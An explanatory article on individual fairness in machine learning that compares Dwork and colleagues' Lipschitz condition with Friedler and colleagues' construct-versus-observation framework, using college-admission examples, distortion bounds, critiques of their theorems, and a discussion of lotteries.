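# Individual Fairness Between Constructs and Observations

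## What are individual fairness, constructs and proxies?

Individual fairness is a standard for decisions about people, especially decisions that an algorithm makes or helps to make, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or parole. It requires that people who are similar for the purpose of the decision receive similar decisions. Computer scientists gave the idea a mathematical form in 2011, and it is now one of the two main approaches to fairness in machine learning. The other, group fairness, compares rates of decisions or errors between groups such as races or sexes. Few people object to the principle of individual fairness as stated, but it is hard to decide who counts as similar.

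### What a college wants and what it has on file

Suppose a college wants able students, and its admissions office has to judge applicants from files containing their school grades and a test score. Ability here is a *construct*, an attribute that matters for a decision but that nobody can observe directly. The test score is a *proxy*, a measured quantity that the college uses in place of the construct. *Measurement* connects the two, and involves deciding what to record, recording it, and assuming something about how the recorded number relates to ability.

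*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) uses a similar college example. The admissions office wants applicants with potential and chooses grit, roughly perseverance toward a chosen goal, as a sign of it. Researchers measure grit with self-report questionnaires, so the office ends up comparing questionnaire answers. The paper lists similar pairs from other decisions: IQ for intelligence, years of experience for knowledge of a job, and a family history of crime for a person's own propensity to commit one. Few people would accept a relative's criminal record as a measure of themselves. The college also has to choose its construct before it measures anything. It might want ability at the time of application or the potential an applicant was born with.

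The vocabulary of constructs and proxies comes from the quantitative social sciences. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to adopt it, arguing that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature result from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement. Their simplest example of a proxy is income, used to measure socioeconomic status. Anyone who uses it assumes that income is related to status in a specific way (in the crudest version, that the two are equal) and that the income figure is correct.

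Either assumption can fail without the other. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system mismeasured income. It counted a claimant's pay over a rolling month, so £1,000 paid on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could pass for a monthly wage of £2,000 and cost the claimant benefits. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of using past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee. Even if the salary records are accurate, this proxy turns existing pay gaps between men and women, or between races, into differences in "quality".

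The kind of error in a measurement also matters. Jacobs and Wallach write a measurement of someone's height as the true height plus an error. If the errors come from an unsteady hand on the ruler, they cancel out over many measurements. On dating websites, where people report their own height, men exaggerate more often than women and by more, and averaging does not remove these errors.

A proxy can also become less reliable over time. A working group at UC San Diego found that the number of entering students with mathematics below high-school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025, and that roughly one in twelve entering students was below middle-school level. The group attributes this to the pandemic, the end of standardized testing in admissions, grade inflation, and more admissions from under-resourced high schools. These figures don't show how much grade inflation alone contributed,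 but a good transcript was probably weaker evidence that a student knew algebra in 2025 than it had been five years before.

### The Lipschitz condition

Later work builds on the definition of individual fairness that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave in *Fairness Through Awareness*, published in conference proceedings in 2012. They had in mind a newspaper report about a credit card company. The company used a tracking network to learn about visitors to its website, including their approximate income and where they shopped, and then decided which cards to show them first. They worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities toward worse offers.

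Their definition uses two distances. One is between people, and is given by a *metric*, a rule that assigns a distance to any two people, small when they are similar for the task. The distance d(x, y) between persons x and y ranges from 0 to 1. The paper requires only that distances are never negative, that the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and that everyone is at distance zero from themselves.

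The other distance is between decisions. A decision in this setting is a set of probabilities, one for each possible outcome: the college gives an applicant a 70% chance of admission and a 30% chance of rejection, and then draws. Write M(x) for the probabilities that x receives and D for the distance between two such sets. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y.

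Individual fairness requires that the decisions for two people be no further apart than the people are. Mathematicians call this kind of requirement a Lipschitz condition; it limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. To measure D, the distance between decisions, Dwork and colleagues first use the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each outcome.

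Say the metric puts two applicants, Ana and Ben, at distance 0.1, and the college gives Ana a 70% chance of admission. If Ben gets 62%, their chances of admission differ by 0.08, and so do their chances of rejection. The distance between their chances is half the sum of these differences, or 0.08. This is below 0.1, so the college meets the condition. If Ben gets 55%, that distance is 0.15 and the college violates the condition. The college can give Ben any chance from 60% to 80% and still meet it.

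Using probabilities lets the college raise the chance of admission gradually. A fixed cutoff gives one applicant a 100% chance and the next applicant none, so the statistical distance between those decisions is 1. The condition allows that only if the metric puts the two applicants as far apart as any two people can be, which is seldom true of people just above and just below a cutoff. Statistical distance doesn't reflect relative differences, however. Chances of 1% and 6% are 0.05 apart, as are chances of 50% and 55%, although one applicant in the first pair is six times as likely to get in as the other. Dwork and colleagues also give a version that takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two applicants' probabilities for either decision. On that scale, the first pair is about 1.79 apart and the second about 0.11.

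The condition only limits how differently people can be treated. It doesn't require different treatment for people who are far apart, so a college that gave every applicant the same chance would satisfy it without choosing among them. In the paper, the decision maker therefore specifies a loss, which measures how bad it would be to give each person each outcome, and then chooses the probabilities with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Decision makers with opposite aims can use the same metric. For example, with a metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can target people with poor credit and another can target people with good credit, and both can comply.

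Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still present the Lipschitz condition as the canonical formulation, with a constant that multiplies the distance between people. They argue that enforcing it for every pair can be too strict, since a few awkward pairs may force large changes to a model. They propose instead to compare each person's prediction with a weighted average over similar people.

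### A metric taken as given

Individual fairness depends on the metric d, which Dwork and colleagues assumed they had. They acknowledged that justifying access to it is "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". Ideally the metric would capture how similar people truly are. Failing that, it would be society's best current approximation, public and open to revision. They expected it to be "externally imposed, for example, by a regulatory body", or proposed by a civil rights organization, so that the company whose decisions it constrains would not choose it. They also pointed out that lenders and colleges already compare people using something like metrics, such as credit scores or combinations of grades and test scores, and they wanted these made public. Later researchers have tried to obtain metrics from human judgements and from data.

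The mathematics works with any metric, as the paper acknowledges. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the metric. If the metric places the graduates of one poor school at distance 1 from everybody else, the college may treat those graduates as differently as it likes and still comply.

### Why not simply compare groups?

Group criteria need no metric, because one can check them by counting, given each person's group, the decision and, for some criteria, what happened afterwards. Demographic parity, which Dwork and colleagues call statistical parity, holds when the same share of each group receives the favourable decision. Equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), holds when people with the same recorded outcome receive the favourable decision at the same rate in every group, so that error rates are equal. Predictive parity,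 which Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) defines for criminal risk scores, holds when, among people scored as high-risk, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

Admission rates can be equal even when the college chooses well from one group and badly from another. Suppose twenty people apply, ten from each of two groups, and four in each group would do well there. If the college admits four from each group, demographic parity holds at 40%, but it may have picked the four able applicants from one group and four weak ones from the other. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without malice, when the college has little data about one of the groups. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which someone picks weak candidates on purpose so that their failure will seem to justify discrimination later.

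Equalized odds would expose that college, since it admitted all of the able applicants from one group and none from the other. So let it change its ways. In each group it now admits two of the four able applicants and two of the six others, going by alphabetical order. The numbers come out like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Able applicants admitted | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
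| Other applicants admitted | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Able people among those admitted | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

All three criteria hold exactly, yet the college has admitted an able applicant called Adams and rejected an equally able one called Young. If the metric measures ability, the distance between them is zero, but their chances of admission were 1 and 0. A lottery that gave every able applicant a one-in-two chance and everyone else a one-in-three chance would produce the same rates on average and treat Adams and Young alike.

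The three criteria could hold together in this example because both groups had the same share of able applicants. Chouldechova shows that when the shares differ, a score that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy predictive parity and have equal error rates as well. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of those marked high-risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the rates of false positives and false negatives, then

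FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Her data concern COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants. With those rates, if PPV and FNR are equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The news organization ProPublica had correctly reported that COMPAS's error rates were unequal, and called it biased for that reason. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that the score satisfied predictive parity.

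Group criteria also face the problem of measurement. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the COMPAS documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Equalized odds and predictive parity treat such a record as the true outcome.

### Which distance?

Suppose now that Ana and Ben are equally able. Ana's school drilled its pupils for the test and she scored 1400, while Ben's school did not and he scored 1250. The distance between them in ability is zero, but a metric based on test scores might put them 0.3 apart. Under the ability metric, the Lipschitz condition requires the college to give them the same chance of admission. Under the score metric, the college can give Ana an 80% chance and Ben a 50% chance and still meet the condition. The reverse can also happen. If a third applicant has the same score as Ana but is much less able, the score metric requires the college to give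 them equal chances, while the ability metric does not.

Dwork and colleagues wrote that the metric should express the truth, by which they seem to have meant something like ability. Much of the later literature instead computes the distance between people from their recorded features, the data that a model receives, because nothing else is available to compute with. Zhao and Ng describe it as a distance between people's "feature representations". *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a review from 2026, likewise defines similar people as those whose recorded features are close, leaving out sensitive ones such as race. But a proof that a model is fair in this sense covers only the recorded features, so it does not yet show that the model treats Ana and Ben fairly.

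Friedler and colleagues identified this gap. They interpret the metric in the 2012 definition as the distance between people's constructs, which they say nobody can know without assuming something about how the records relate to the constructs. They posted their paper as a preprint in September 2016, and a shorter version, *The (Im)possibility of fairness*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in April 2021. Both versions begin by distinguishing people as they are from people as recorded, with a separate distance for each.

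## How does the framework describe a decision?

In their 2016 paper, Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as a series of mappings between three metric spaces. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its members. One space represents people as they are, another represents people as recorded, and the third represents the outcomes people may receive.

The *construct space* contains the people and their true distances from one another for the task. If a college cares about potential, intelligence and diligence, this space records how much of each trait every applicant has and how similar that makes any two applicants. These distances are correct by assumption. The *observed space* contains the same applicants as their files represent them, with distances computed from grades, scores and questionnaire answers. The *decision space* contains the possible outcomes and the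 distances between them. The outcomes could be admission and rejection, or predictions of how well each applicant will do, to which the college then applies a cutoff.

The *observation process*, written g, connects the construct space to the observed space by turning a person p into a record g(p). With full access to the true attributes X₁, X₂ and so on, the college would reach the right outcome o by some function f:

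o = f(X₁, X₂, …).

The college knows neither the attributes nor f. An algorithm instead learns a function f̃ of the recorded features Y₁, Y₂ and so on, and produces

õ = f̃(Y₁, Y₂, …),

in the hope that õ is close to o. A better algorithm improves f̃, but it cannot restore anything about an applicant that went missing between the X's and the Y's.

### From a person to a record

Friedler and colleagues give five examples of a construct and the attribute that stands in for it:

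| Outcome to predict | Construct | Recorded attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in college | Intelligence | IQ |
| Performance in college | Success in high school | Grade point average |
| Reoffending | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |
| Reoffending | Aversion to risk | Age |
| Productivity at work | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |

In the framework, recorded features can depart from constructs in several ways. A feature may be a noisy version of a construct, as when an applicant would score differently on an IQ test taken a week later. It may mix several constructs in unknown proportions. Grades, for example, probably reflect both ability and diligence, but a transcript doesn't show how much of each. A feature may also be unrelated to the constructs. If a relative's convictions had no connection with a person's own propensity to commit crime, a parole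 board that recorded them would be adding an irrelevant attribute. Finally, the records may omit a construct, as a file that holds only an IQ score omits diligence.

Each of these failures can change the distances between people. Noise and irrelevant attributes can separate applicants who are truly alike, omission can make different applicants look identical, and mixing can do either. An example of omission is a file that records only IQ, which puts a diligent applicant and a lazy one with the same score at distance zero.

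Grit, the paper's main example, turned out to involve mixing. Students who fill in a grit questionnaire rate how well statements about persistence describe them. Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, found that the ratings also depend on the students' classmates. They compared successive years at the same school, using data on 206,589 final-year students in 562 Mexican high schools. Self-rated grit rose with a student's own grades and fell as schoolmates' grades rose, probably because students with hard-working classmates judge themselves by a higher standard. In an American school district, students whose classmates had better grades also thought that "a lot of homework" meant more hours. The researchers call this effect reference bias, and students can show it while answering truthfully.

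This matters to colleges because they compare applicants from different schools. In 15 American charter schools, students whose self-rated grit was higher than their schoolmates' were more likely to have a college degree six years later. Yet at schools with higher average ratings, a smaller share of students graduated from college. Lira and colleagues also gave 802 of the students a computer task in which they could either practise simple subtraction or play games and watch videos. Doing more subtraction was associated with a better chance of graduating, both within and between schools. None of this was an experiment, so some other difference between the schools could explain the reversal, and tasks of this kind are noisy. The evidence suggests that a grit questionnaire gives some useful information for comparing applicants from the same school but can mislead when a college compares applicants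 from different schools. The same measurement can therefore be adequate for one group of people and poor for another.

### A definition with two thresholds

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as a property of the whole route from the construct space to the decision space. They fix two small numbers, ε and ε′. A mapping f from people to decisions is (ε, ε′)-fair if, for every pair of people x and y,

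d_P(x, y) ≤ ε implies d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′,

where d_P is the distance between people in the construct space and d_O the distance between decisions. In words, people within ε of each other must receive decisions within ε′ of each other.

Suppose three applicants, Carla, Dan and Eve, have a true readiness for college of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two applicants is the difference in their readiness, and the distance between two decisions is the difference in their chances of admission. Suppose also that ε is 0.05 and ε′ is 0.10. Carla and Dan are 0.02 apart, which is less than ε, so their chances must be within ten percentage points of each other. Eve is 0.30 from Carla and 0.32 from Dan, both more than ε, so the definition places no direct limit on how much her chance of admission can differ from theirs.

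The Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues would instead allow Carla's and Dan's chances to differ by only two percentage points. If Carla has an 80% chance, it would also require Eve to have at least a 50% chance, whereas under the two-threshold definition Eve's chance could be zero. For two people who are exactly alike, the Lipschitz condition requires the same probabilities, while the two-threshold definition allows a gap of up to ε′.

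Distant applicants can still constrain each other indirectly if there are enough people between them. Suppose the pool also included applicants with readiness 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. Six steps of 0.05 would then lead from Eve to Carla. The chance of admission could change by at most 0.10 at each step, so Eve's chance could be at most 0.60 below Carla's. If the pool has a gap between them, no such limit exists. How well the definition protects an applicant therefore depends partly on who else applies.

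The two definitions are still closely related, since a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly when it is (ε, ε)-fair for every value of ε. Friedler and colleagues' definition is weaker because it fixes one pair of thresholds. Someone has to choose those thresholds, and if ε is 0.05, the definition doesn't directly protect two applicants who are 0.06 apart.

### Distortion

The college cannot apply either definition to readiness itself, since it sees only scores. It therefore matters how much the observation process changes the distances between people. Friedler and colleagues measure this by *additive distortion*. For a mapping f from a space X to a space Y, the distortion ρ_f is the smallest number such that

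|d_X(p, q) − d_Y(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ_f

for every pair p and q. To find it, one takes each pair, computes how much the distance between them changes, and keeps the largest change.

Say that Carla scores 0.71 on the admissions test, Dan 0.60 and Eve 0.41.

| Pair | Distance in readiness | Distance in score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla and Dan | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Carla and Eve | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
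| Dan and Eve | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The distortion is 0.13. Carla and Eve each scored 0.01 too high, so the distance between them is unchanged. Dan scored 0.12 too low. Together, his error and Eve's reduce the distance between them by 0.13.

Distortion ignores errors that everybody shares. If the test marked every applicant down by 0.10, the distortion would be zero. It would also be zero if the test reversed the scale, giving an applicant with readiness 0.70 a score of 0.30, because a distance doesn't show who is ahead. Dan is ahead of Carla by 0.02 in readiness and behind her by 0.11 in score, a swing of 0.13, but the figure for the pair is only 0.09, the difference between the two distances. A college that wants the readiest applicants has to know which end of the scale means more ready, but the distances are enough for treating similar people similarly. Friedler and colleagues say more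 generally that nobody needs to be able to reconstruct the constructs from the records, so long as people with similar constructs have similar records.

Distortion is also a worst-case measure. Ten thousand applicants make about fifty million pairs, and a single pair determines the distortion. A test that was exact for everyone but Dan could still have a high distortion. This is a harsh way to grade tests, but it suits a standard meant to hold for every pair of people. Friedler and colleagues mention that other distortion measures in the same family account for the changes in all pairs, and they use different tools to compare groups.

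Any mapping has a distortion, including the full mapping from people to decisions. If that mapping has distortion ρ, people within ε of each other receive decisions within ε + ρ of each other, so low distortion implies a form of fairness. But a mapping can be fair in this sense and still have high distortion. For example, giving every applicant the same chance shrinks every distance to zero, so the distortion equals the largest distance between any two applicants.

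In practice nobody can fill in the readiness column of the table, so any claim that a test has low distortion rests on an assumption or on indirect evidence.

### Recorded outcomes

Friedler and colleagues (2016) use a single decision space, which they contrast with the examples in *Fairness Through Awareness*. In one example, an employer deliberately picks weak minority candidates to interview and hires none of them. Friedler and colleagues treat hiring as the decision, which makes the discrimination visible.

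The version they published in 2021 has four spaces, because outcomes pass through measurement as well. A college wants students who will succeed there, but its records of earlier students may show only their grades after the first year. The 2021 version therefore separates true from recorded outcomes in the same way as it separates true from recorded attributes. Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, restate the model with examples from lending alongside those from college admissions:

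| Space | College | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Construct feature space | Intelligence | Frugality |
| Observed feature space | IQ | Ratio of debt to credit |
| Construct decision space | Success in college | Creditworthiness |
| Observed decision space | College grades | Loan default |

The extra space shows a kind of error that the three-space model hides. An algorithm trained on earlier students' first-year grades predicts first-year grades. If engineering courses grade more harshly than others, the algorithm may mark down applicants who resemble past engineering students, however well those students did in the end. A perfect measure of readiness would not correct this, because the error is in the record of the outcome. The COMPAS developers' use of a new arrest to stand for reoffending is another example.

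In the 2021 version, individual fairness relates the two construct spaces by requiring that people with similar true attributes receive similar true decisions. An actual algorithm connects the two observed spaces, so guaranteeing fairness now requires assumptions about both applicants' records and outcome records.

In this framework, "decision" covers both admission, which a college gives to an applicant, and success in college, which happens later and which the college tries to predict. Similar predictions lead to similar treatment only if the step from prediction to admission also treats similar people alike. A cutoff may not do this, because it can separate two nearly equal predictions.

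### What makes a distance true?

The framework relies on true distances between people, but the constructs in the 2021 version represent only the best current understanding of what matters for a task. They depend on present ideas and practices, and Friedler and colleagues do not intend them as a timeless ideal.

Grit, which psychologists defined as perseverance of effort combined with consistency of interest, illustrates the caveat. *Much ado about grit* (Credé and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 88 samples with 66,807 people, found that grit correlates very strongly with conscientiousness, an older and broader trait, and only moderately with performance. It also found that perseverance is the more useful half of grit. *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) found that perseverance is almost indistinguishable from productiveness, one part of conscientiousness,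 while consistency of interest seemed to measure something distinct.

Suppose a college reads this research and replaces grit with perseverance as its construct. Two applicants who persevere equally but differ in how often they change their interests were some distance apart before and are now at distance zero, although neither the applicants nor their measurements have changed. A true distance in this framework therefore depends on how the task is described. It is the distance the college would find if it could see the attributes it has chosen and had settled how much each one counts. Distortion measures how far the records depart from that description, not whether the description is a good one.

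Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height involves a choice, since shoes or a wheelchair may matter to someone designing a workplace. Once that choice is made, averaging many readings cancels out random errors. Averaging repeated answers to a grit questionnaire still leaves reference bias, because students rate themselves by the standards of their own school.

The college's choice between ability at admission and potential at birth also matters. Friedler and colleagues use a single construct space for both. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this merges innate potential with realized ability. They put a separate "potential space" before the construct space, with upbringing and schooling leading from one to the other. Two people born with the same potential can then differ widely in ability by eighteen, before anyone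 has tested them. The extra space shows whether a difference arose during their lives or from the measurement. It doesn't determine whether the college should compare applicants by potential or by ability, and people disagree about who should make that choice.

Poe and El Mestari doubt that constructs are worth having. They object that the construct spaces are unknowable, so any claim about how observation distorts them rests on assumption. This objection is too strong, because we can have evidence about something nobody observes directly. For example, Lira and colleagues could not see anyone's grit, but they had good reason to distrust comparisons of self-rated grit between schools.

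They also object that a decision maker may care about only the specific standard and not the abstract one, as when a lender cares only about default. This seems right for many lenders, who lose money when a borrower defaults whether or not the borrower was frugal. For them, the true and recorded outcomes are nearly the same. But individual fairness requires a distance between applicants at the time of the decision, before any of them has repaid or defaulted. The natural choice is the difference in their risk of default, but nobody can observe an individual's risk either.

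## When does fair treatment on measured data carry over to the constructs?

A college can check from its files whether it treats applicants with similar records similarly, but this shows that it treats similar applicants similarly only if the records represent the applicants well. Friedler and colleagues prove that fairness on the records carries over to the applicants if measurement hardly changes the distances between them. They call this assumption WYSIWYG ("what you see is what you get") and suggest thinking of the permitted distortion as a very small number, like 0.01. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states the assumption more loosely. It treats the construct and observed spaces as essentially equal, so that any distortion between them is irrelevant to fairness. This is a slight overstatement, because the fairness guarantee still depends on the distortion.

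### Adding up the distortions

The college also needs an *individual fairness mechanism*, which Friedler and colleagues define as a mapping from records to decisions that has low distortion and assigns each available decision to at least one record. They call the second requirement richness, and it rules out rejecting everyone.

Call the distortion of the measurement δ and the distortion of the rule δ′. Let x and y be two applicants whose true distance is at most ε, g(x) and g(y) their records, and h the rule. Measurement changes the distance between the two by at most δ, so

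d̂(g(x), g(y)) ≤ ε + δ,

where d̂ is the distance between records. The rule changes that distance by at most δ′, so

d_O(h(g(x)), h(g(y))) ≤ ε + δ + δ′.

This is Theorem 4.1 of the 2016 paper, which does not give the sum explicitly. If ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01 and δ′ is 0.02, the bound is 0.08, so applicants whose readiness for college differs by at most 0.05 have chances of admission that differ by at most eight percentage points. The 2021 version separates true from recorded outcomes and adds a term for the distortion between them. If first-year grades distort success in college by 0.03, the bound rises to 0.11.

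A similar guarantee holds for a rule M that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the records:

D(M(g(x)), M(g(y))) ≤ d̂(g(x), g(y)) ≤ d(x, y) + δ.

The rule therefore also satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the constructs, with a slack of δ. If δ is 0.01, two applicants who are exactly alike may have chances one percentage point apart. If the college lets chances change twice as fast as scores, the slack doubles.

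The Lipschitz version leaves the college more freedom than the definition based on distortion, which counts shrinking as well as stretching. If two applicants' scores are 0.30 apart, a mechanism with a δ′ of 0.02 has to give them chances of admission that are between 28 and 32 percentage points apart. Friedler and colleagues say their mechanism *can* treat people differently if they are far apart, but their definition requires it to, even though the proof uses only the limit on stretching.

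These guarantees weaken as δ grows. The admissions test in the earlier example had a distortion of 0.13, and Carla's and Dan's scores differed by 0.11 although their readiness differed by 0.02. A college that sets each applicant's chance of admission equal to their score gives Carla 71% and Dan 60%. This gap is within the 0.15 that the Lipschitz guarantee allows.

Random error alone can make δ large. Suppose every score equals readiness plus a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Among ten thousand applicants, the largest errors in each direction will be nearly 0.04, so the distortion, which depends on the worst pair, will be close to 0.08. Friedler and colleagues say that the usual techniques for learning from noisy data can handle random error under WYSIWYG. Those techniques may handle errors on average, but the theorem applies to every pair of applicants.

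Fair treatment is easier to guarantee for most pairs of applicants than for all pairs. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) studies data deliberately altered so that a lender cannot infer race or sex from it, but its reasoning also applies to measurement error if scores and readiness share a scale. Suppose at most 1% of applicants have scores that are off by more than 0.005. Any two of the other applicants are then at most 0.01 further apart in score than in readiness. A Lipschitz rule based on scores can therefore exceed the difference in treatment that readiness allows by more than 0.01 only for pairs that include one of the badly scored 1%. Such pairs make up at most about 2% of the total, or roughly one million of the fifty million pairs among ten thousand applicants.

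In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) define fairness with this kind of allowance, partly because exact fairness on a sample of people does not in general extend to the population the sample came from. They acknowledge that their definition protects neither single individuals nor small groups. If Dan alone has a bad score, only 9,999 of the fifty million pairs can go wrong, but these are all the pairs that include him.

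### Which mapping has to be accurate?

The 2016 wording of WYSIWYG has a loophole. It requires that some mapping with low distortion exist between the construct space and the observed space, and it doesn't require the college's own measurement to be that mapping. Suppose the admissions office mixed up two files:

| Applicant | Readiness | Score on file |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dan | 0.72 | 0.40 |
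| Eve | 0.40 | 0.72 |

A mapping with zero distortion exists. It sends Carla to 0.70, Dan to 0.72 and Eve to 0.40, and all three scores are on file. But the actual measurement gives Dan 0.40 and Eve 0.72. It widens the gap between Carla and Dan from 0.02 to 0.30, so its distortion is 0.28. If the college again sets chances equal to scores, Carla gets 70% and Dan 40%. With δ and δ′ both zero, Theorem 4.1 would have guaranteed that their chances differ by at most two percentage points.

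The loophole remains even under the more charitable reading that the 2016 paper's college example suggests, in which there is "some way to use a combination of these scores" to compare applicants correctly. Whenever no two applicants share a record, some lookup table converts every record into the correct readiness. Here the table would convert 0.40 into 0.72 and 0.72 into 0.40, but its existence doesn't help a college that doesn't have it.

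The 2021 wording excludes the mix-up because it requires the observation process itself to maintain people's relative positions for the task. However, it doesn't give a numerical bound, which the theorem needs. The most useful form of the assumption combines both requirements by stating that the college's actual observation process has distortion at most δ. The 2016 proof already depends on this, since it compares the distance between two people with the distance between their own records.

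### Yes-or-no decisions

Most colleges accept or reject each applicant outright rather than assigning a chance of admission. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 0.65, and that Fay scores 0.651 and Gus 0.649. Fay is admitted and Gus is rejected, so their decisions differ by 1 although their scores differ by only 0.002. If the measurement has a distortion of 0.01, Fay and Gus differ by at most 0.012 in readiness. The college therefore violates (ε, ε′)-fairness for any ε of 0.012 or more and any ε′ below 1.

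Friedler and colleagues generalize this in Theorem 4.2, which states that if the possible decisions are separate outcomes, such as yes and no, and the college uses all of them, its rule cannot be fair even under WYSIWYG.

The proof starts from one applicant's record and expands a circle around it until the circle contains people with different decisions. The next step is to conclude that a much smaller circle near the edge must also contain people with different decisions, supposedly because the rule is injective, meaning that no two people receive the same decision. But a yes-or-no rule for more than two people can't be injective. The proof needs people close together on opposite sides of the cutoff, and nothing in the theorem ensures that there are any.

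A college might have a pool of applicants whose readiness is either between 0.20 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.80. Its test measures readiness exactly, so WYSIWYG holds, and it admits everyone above 0.50. This rule admits some applicants and rejects others, yet it is fair because any two applicants within 0.05 of each other receive the same decision. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar case in lending, where a metric based on something like credit scores splits people into two tight clusters that are very far apart. The Lipschitz condition doesn't stop a lender from showing one cluster a better loan.

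A yes-or-no rule is fair for an ε of 0.05 and an ε′ below 1 exactly when no admitted applicant is within 0.05 of a rejected one. With only Carla, Dan and Eve in the pool, the college can admit Carla and Dan, reject Eve and be fair. Once other applicants fill the space between them in steps of 0.05, it has to admit everybody or nobody. Ten thousand applicants spread evenly over the scale are on average 0.0001 from their nearest neighbour, so a gap of 0.05 is very unlikely just where the college wants its cutoff. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but its warning holds for most large pools.

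Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove a sounder version for the Lipschitz condition. They require the set of possible feature values to be convex, so every point on the straight line between two possible people is also a possible person. A yes-or-no rule that uses both answers must then switch somewhere along such a line, and people on either side of the switch get opposite decisions however close they are, which violates the condition for any Lipschitz constant and any slack below 1. The result also needs an assumption that the paper leaves out, that people with nearly identical features are nearly zero apart under the metric. Without it, everybody could be at distance 1 from everybody else, and any rule would satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

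The bound in Theorem 4.2 also has a wrong sign. In the theorem, ε is the distortion of the measurement and δ is a distance between records. Friedler and colleagues find two people with different decisions whose records are at most δ apart, and conclude that their true distance is at most δ − ε. WYSIWYG implies only a bound of δ + ε, because the measurement may have made the two look closer than they are. If the pool has no gaps, the error is often harmless, because the proof can start from a pair whose records are at most δ − 2ε apart and still reach δ − ε. This fails when δ is less than 2ε.

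For example, suppose everyone's readiness is either at most 0.50 or above 0.51, and the test marks the upper group down by 0.01. The distortion is then 0.01, and the scores have no gap. If the college admits everyone who scores above 0.50, it separates people whose scores are almost identical, but any two people it separates are more than 0.01 apart in readiness. With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.015, the printed theorem implies that the college must be unfair to some pair within 0.005 of each other in readiness, but no such pair exists. The corrected bound of 0.025 holds.

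The theorem also depends on how one measures distance between decisions. The proof sets the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, which suits admission and rejection. Suppose a college awards scholarships at eleven levels, from 0% to 100% of fees in steps of ten, and that neighbouring levels are 0.10 apart. If it rounds each student's readiness to the nearest level, two students within 0.05 of each other are never more than one level apart. The rule is therefore fair for an ε′ of 0.10, even though the outcomes are still discrete.

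### Lotteries and their costs

Dwork and colleagues avoid the problem by using chances of admission that rise gradually. Suppose the chance is zero up to a readiness of 0.40 and then rises by two percentage points for every 0.01, reaching 100% at 0.90. Applicants whose readiness differs by at most 0.05 then have chances within ten percentage points of each other, and Fay and Gus get almost the same chance.

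This lowers the quality of the college's intake. If the pool has no gaps and applicants within 0.05 of each other must have chances within ten percentage points, the chance of admission has to rise from 0% to 100% over nearly half the scale. Under the rule above, an applicant with a readiness of 0.85 has a 90% chance and one with 0.45 has a 10% chance. If the college draws separately for each of them, there is a 1% chance that it will admit the weaker applicant and reject the stronger.

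Separate draws also give equal applicants different decisions, 45.5% of the time for two people who each have a 65% chance of admission. The college could instead draw one random cutoff for everybody and admit those whose chance is at or above it. Wu and colleagues show that two people then receive different decisions with a probability equal to the difference between their chances, so people with equal chances always get the same decision. But the number of places filled depends heavily on a single draw, and once the college has made it, somebody just below the cutoff is rejected, as with an ordinary cutoff.

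One proposed compromise sorts people into random buckets, so that close pairs usually land together, and gives each bucket its own cutoff. In a worked example, there is at least a three-in-four chance that 76% or more of the pairs within 0.05 of each other receive the same decision.

Some science funders already draw lots to choose among proposals. New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025). The New Zealand council draws among all proposals above a quality threshold, so a clearly stronger proposal can lose to a weaker one. The Swiss foundation estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose range lies wholly above the funding line and draws lots among those whose range includes the line.

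Goldberg and colleagues prove that a tiny change in the estimate for one proposal can switch either method from an equal lottery among all proposals to a choice with no randomness. A lottery therefore doesn't guarantee similar chances for similar proposals. They also prove that a funder with a complete probability model of its reviews can always do at least as well, in expected value, by choosing without randomness. In their view, the case for lotteries is that funders have no such model.

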